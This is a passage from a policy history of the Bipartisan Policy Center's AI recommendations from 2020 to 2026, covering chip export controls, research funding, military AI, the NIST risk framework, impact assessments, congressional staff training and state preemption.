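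The three-country arrangement that BPC and CSET wanted came only in 2023, after the American rules. The United States later relaxed part of its chip policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved customers in China. The next month the Commerce Department moved licence applications for some such chips from presumptive denial to case-by-case review. BPC and CSET had criticised case-by-case review for equipment in 2020.

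Enforcement of export controls was still in dispute in late 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

### Research spending

The government did not come close to the $25 billion target. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* put non-defence spending on AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. BPC and CNAS's target also included defence, but defence would have had to supply almost $22 billion to make up the difference, more than five times the 2020 estimate. The Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion for AI that year, although that figure was counted more narrowly than the 2020 estimate.

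Like CNAS, NSCAI set its own targets. *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came with a funding table and draft legislation, and called for the immediate doubling that BPC and CNAS endorsed. NSCAI's 2021 final report raised the target to $16 billion for non-defence research in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Spending in 2025 was about a fifth of that year's target.

Federal funding kept pace with a more modest plan. In 2020 the president's council of science advisers recommended raising non-defence AI spending from $1 billion a year to $10 billion by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*. Steady growth towards that goal would have reached about $3.2 billion in 2025, almost exactly what CSIS reported. Funding grew by about 27% a year, but BPC and CNAS had asked for 38% from a higher starting point.

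Private investment grew by much more in dollar terms, and CSIS put the US total for AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. BPC and CNAS wanted public money for basic research that companies had little reason to fund, and they already knew that five large US technology companies had spent $80.5 billion on research of all kinds in 2018. The growth in private investment does not by itself answer their argument, but it does weaken the broader worry that the United States would fall behind in AI without a fivefold increase in federal research spending.

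### Limits on military AI

BPC and CSET's proposal to confine machine learning to less dangerous military uses had fewer prominent backers. NSCAI put more emphasis on speed, and its 2021 final report urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The Pentagon did not adopt a general limit on dangerous uses. Its 2023 policy on autonomous weapons permits such uses if they meet its requirements for testing, senior review of some systems, and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

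Project Maven was a tool for searching drone video when BPC and CSET praised it in 2020. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

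Palantir, which had helped fund BPC's papers, replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If old intelligence caused the strike, a more accurate model might have made the same mistake. Reliance on AI is a separate issue, and closer to what BPC and CSET feared when they asked for research on how much operators trust machines under stress.

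Helping to choose targets is a critical task because a failure can kill civilians, whether the fault lies in the software, the data or the person approving the strike. Under BPC and CSET's recommendation, the Pentagon would have had to show that Maven met much higher standards before using it this way. The House's version would not have required that, because agencies could give priority to non-critical tasks and still use AI to select targets.

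## How BPC advised Congress and agencies from 2021 to 2024

Hurd, one of the two members of Congress who had worked with BPC on the strategy, left office in January 2021. Over the next four years, BPC wrote to federal agencies, held meetings with experts and taught congressional staff about AI. Its technology team also worked on other subjects, including data privacy, cybersecurity, broadband and space.

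### Letters to NIST

In the National AI Initiative Act, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for public advice in July 2021, and BPC submitted its *Response to NIST RFI on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* in August. BPC wrote to NIST again in May and October 2022 about successive drafts of the framework.

In the 2021 letter, BPC asked NIST to treat health care, lending, criminal justice and housing differently from low-risk areas. Since measures of fairness conflict, it wanted guidance on which measure suits each use. It also wanted checks on both a system's results and the process behind them, because some online systems change with every user's input and a fair system could quickly become discriminatory.

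BPC also proposed grading federal agencies on whether they applied the framework to their AI programmes. It wanted to do this with the IT scorecard that Hurd had wanted to copy, which is based on the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA). Grading would have made the voluntary framework close to compulsory for agencies.

NIST published the framework in January 2023. It organised the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

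| BPC's request in 2021 | What NIST did in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Keep the framework voluntary | Kept it voluntary |
| Treat high-risk sectors differently | Wrote one framework for all sectors and left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept |
| Advise which fairness measure suits which use | Discussed fairness and bias, but did not match measures to uses |
| Consider the effects of different kinds of error | Included false positive and false negative rates among measures of accuracy |
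| Grade agencies through the FITARA scorecard | Did not include it |

BPC's *Comments in Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2023), a letter to a Commerce Department agency, said BPC had recommended accepting that some risk is inevitable but requiring organisations to be open about how they judged it. BPC thought NIST's framework had largely achieved this. But the framework is voluntary, so it cannot require openness from a company that ignores it. BPC had recognised this problem in its second letter to NIST, which said companies needed "more substantial incentives" to adopt the framework.

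The overlap between BPC's requests and the framework is weak evidence of influence. NIST had said in its request for advice that the framework would be voluntary, so BPC was supporting a decision NIST had already made. Some of what BPC later presented as its own advice also came from NIST. In 2023, BPC quoted its 2021 letter as recommending that AI risk management be "law- and regulation-agnostic", meaning it should work under any legal system. In the letter, that phrase appears in a list of attributes that NIST had drafted for comment, and BPC added nothing to that item. NIST did less with the requests that went beyond its plan, such as the scorecard.

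NIST added guidance on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. BPC had asked for nearly the opposite on diversity in 2021, when it wanted the framework to encourage companies to involve more people from under-represented groups in AI development. Texas created the kind of incentive BPC thought companies needed with a 2025 law that gives a company a defence against penalties if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI guidance and finds a violation through its own review.

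### H.Res. 1250 as a credential

BPC opened its 2021 letter to NIST by describing its "central role in developing a national strategy on artificial intelligence for Congress". It said the strategy had passed the House as "concurrent resolution H.Res.1250", but H.Res. 1250 was a simple resolution, and the concurrent one never left committee. The legal difference is small, though a reader who knew the terms might have thought that Hurd and Kelly had sought the Senate's agreement to the text the House adopted.

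In June 2023, BPC responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had asked how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable, for example through audits. BPC said the goals of any such policy should match "the U.S. AI national strategy, as articulated in" the National AI Initiative Act and H.Res. 1250. It then referred to the two together as the US government's strategy.

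The description fits the Act, which is a law, but not H.Res. 1250, which recorded the opinion of one chamber in a Congress that had ended more than two years earlier. BPC disclosed to NTIA that its own papers had supplied several of the resolution's recommendations, but it was still asking the agency to follow, as government policy, principles that BPC had helped to write. This made little practical difference, because the principles are broad enough to support almost any policy on accountability and BPC could have made the same argument from the Act alone.

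### Impact assessments

BPC's most substantial project in these years was on impact assessments, in which an organisation records how an AI system could affect people and how it made decisions about the system. BPC's *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments* says that these were the most contentious issue in the 2020 talks. The experts disagreed about what form the assessments should take and how they should deal with bias.

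To look for agreement, BPC held four separate meetings between February and July 2022, with academics, government officials, companies and civil society groups. It then identified six goals that had emerged across all four:

- look beyond binding law
- repeat the assessment instead of doing it once
- measure more than accuracy
- fit the assessment to the particular use
- involve people other than computer scientists
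- cover the system's whole life, not only its deployment

Meeting each group separately made it easier to see what they had in common, but the groups did not have to bargain with one another. The goals are also so general that a bank and a civil rights group could both agree to measure more than accuracy and still disagree about how much bias in a lending system is too much. A similar disagreement had divided the experts in 2020.

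BPC wanted assessments to produce accountability through documentation "rather than to instill fear of liability", which makes sense because a company that fears a lawsuit may write down as little as possible. But a company that does not fear one also has less reason to fix the problems it finds. BPC's experts mostly wanted to try a voluntary framework before considering binding rules, so in 2022 they were not ready to say what should happen to a company that found a problem and did not fix it.

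### Other reports and the question of high risk

BPC published a report on AI policy in the European Union in 2022 and held an event on whether the EU could end up setting US policy and standards. This was a practical question because American companies that sell in Europe have to follow European law. In 2023, BPC published a series on five difficulties Congress faces in legislating on face recognition.

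BPC's 2023 explainer *Defining High-Risk, High-Reward AI* addressed how to decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need stricter rules, a gap in the risk-based approach. BPC argued that rules for high-risk uses should be strict but should not prohibit those with large benefits. It called for policymakers and other interested groups to agree on which uses belong in each category.

Three years after it first recommended a risk-based approach, BPC said it was still an "open question" in the United States which AI uses should count as high-risk. The four sensitive areas it had named to NIST in 2021 offered a starting point. The European Commission had proposed a list of high-risk uses in April 2021, including hiring and credit scoring. Until Congress or an agency chooses a list, nobody knows which companies the stricter rules would bind, though consensus may be worth waiting for.

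### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023, BPC told NTIA that the spread of generative AI had led experts in several sectors to recommend legislation "sooner rather than later". BPC also recommended legislation. It wanted Congress to pass one or more AI laws with broad requirements to protect civil rights, and agencies to write the detailed regulations. Companies could then use international standards or trusted frameworks to show that they complied.

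This moved BPC closer to EPIC, which in 2020 had criticised BPC's reliance on optional standards. It is unclear how much closer, because BPC said the new requirements might only clarify how existing laws apply to AI. BPC said they might also close gaps in those laws, but did not say which gaps.

As in 2020, BPC wanted rules to vary with how AI is used, build on existing law, and leave an important role for voluntary standards. It also repeated its call for a federal privacy law, but now warned that strict limits on processing personal data could stop developers from testing whether their systems are biased. A lender barred from holding data on race, for example, will find it hard to check whether its system treats applicants of different races equally.

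BPC also began objecting to the growing number of state and local AI laws. By 2023 New York City required bias audits of some automated hiring tools, Illinois regulated AI in video job interviews, and Colorado restricted algorithms in insurance. BPC argued that differing rules confuse companies and make it harder for authorities to coordinate enforcement. It had already told NIST in 2021 that states should adopt federal standards. But Congress had passed no general AI law for the states to follow, and NIST's framework was voluntary.

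### Teaching congressional staff

In 2024 BPC began AI 101, a programme of workshops and online material for congressional staff. BPC's *Presentation to Research America on AI* (2023), given that October to a group that campaigns for medical research, had already covered two of the programme's topics, the history of AI and common AI terms.

Tom Romanoff, then BPC's technology director, said the "AI 101" programme was for staff who did not necessarily work on AI legislation, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed ‘AI 101’ for Congress*. BPC planned workshops in four parts, starting with the fundamentals, and meant to use questions from the first session to shape the others. Romanoff also hoped to try some workshops in the states.

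Google was the lead financial sponsor. BPC disclosed in its announcement that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sat on BPC's President's Council. Romanoff told The Hill that Google had no role in writing the curriculum, which BPC developed with guidance from Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions.

Google contributed more than money. In *Simplifying Capitol Hill*, an article for Carnegie Mellon, Monahan described the programme as a partnership that drew on Google's "ability to create resources and a platform". This is compatible with Romanoff's statement, since a company can provide a platform without choosing what goes on it. But Google had a direct interest in how Congress regulated AI. Independence from Google would have mattered most in the later workshops, because choosing which risks to teach leaves much more room for bias than defining machine learning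 does.

By late 2025, BPC said it had "briefed and engaged hundreds of Hill staffers" through AI 101, according to the copy of its article in Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*. Congress employs well over 10,000 people, so the programme probably reached a small share of them. BPC did not give an exact number, say how many staffers attended a full workshop, or report whether participants understood AI better afterwards.

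In a 2023 project by BPC and Carnegie Mellon, graduate students used ChatGPT's technology to build a tool that could search ten years of congressional bills, answer questions about them and link each answer to the text. Several congressional offices asked for access, Monahan reported, but Romanoff held back a wide release because some of the tool's answers were made up.

### AI and employment

BPC returned to the subject of its first 2020 paper with new interviews and a meeting of experts from business, labour, civil society and universities. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably made them more candid, but readers cannot check whether a view came from an employer or a union.

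Nearly all the participants expected AI to disrupt some jobs, but they disagreed about how many. Some thought white-collar work was more exposed, and some worried about entry-level office jobs in particular. BPC also reviewed early studies in which AI helped the least productive workers most, and one in which it made consultants worse at certain tasks.

In 2020 BPC made 25 recommendations on the workforce, but this time it listed areas to explore, such as training, the social safety net and workplace rules. This was reasonable given how little evidence there was. A Census Bureau survey in late 2023 found that only 3.9% of US businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, and one academic told BPC that adoption had been "low, slow, and extremely uneven".

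### BPC and Congress's own AI projects

In late 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with outside experts. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists no one from BPC among the attendees of the last three forums.

BPC did not take part in the Senate's seventh, eighth or ninth forums in 2023, but many people and organisations connected with the 2020 papers did. Turner Lee attended the seventh and a CSET researcher the eighth. The ninth, on national security, included Schmidt, who had said in 2020 that too few people were having this conversation. Another CSET researcher, two people from CNAS, and Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, also attended.

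The senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. They adopted NSCAI's target of $32 billion a year for non-defence federal research spending, rather than the $25 billion that BPC and CNAS had proposed. No known record shows that BPC helped write the roadmap or the report that a bipartisan House task force released on 17 December 2024 (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). BPC may still have talked to the members or their staff, as think tanks often do.

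On the day the report came out, BPC's partner organisation, BPC Action (2024), publicly urged House leaders of both parties to keep the task force going in the next Congress. It argued that the task force's work would help create jobs and keep the country competitive.

### Severe risks from advanced AI

BPC wrote little about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. In 2021 it said that Hollywood's intelligent robots often led people to overestimate AI. Its June 2023 letter to NTIA covered bias, privacy, jobs and innovation, but not catastrophic risk. The subject had entered mainstream debate by then. In March, researchers and technology executives had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In December, the Senate devoted one of its forums to "doomsday scenarios".

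BPC had come closest to addressing severe risks in its national security paper with CSET, which dealt with accidents and unintended escalation. Its later approach was less suited to such risks because it sorted AI by use. That works for a system that screens job applicants, but less well for a general-purpose model. People can use such a model for thousands of tasks, and it could be dangerous before anyone has chosen one, for example because it can help someone build a weapon. BPC could reply that its approach allows stricter rules where the stakes are higher, but regulators would then need to test the model itself, and BPC did not ask NTIA for such tests.

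### BPC's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. BPC concluded that federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, would depend on a federal standard to replace state laws. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, it recommended limited preemption together with clear rules on privacy, impact assessments, transparency and enforcement. This was consistent with BPC's complaints since 2021 about differing state laws, but it now put more emphasis on what Congress would have to pass first. BPC Action's next listed AI item, a one-page brief from July 2026, was about learning and work.
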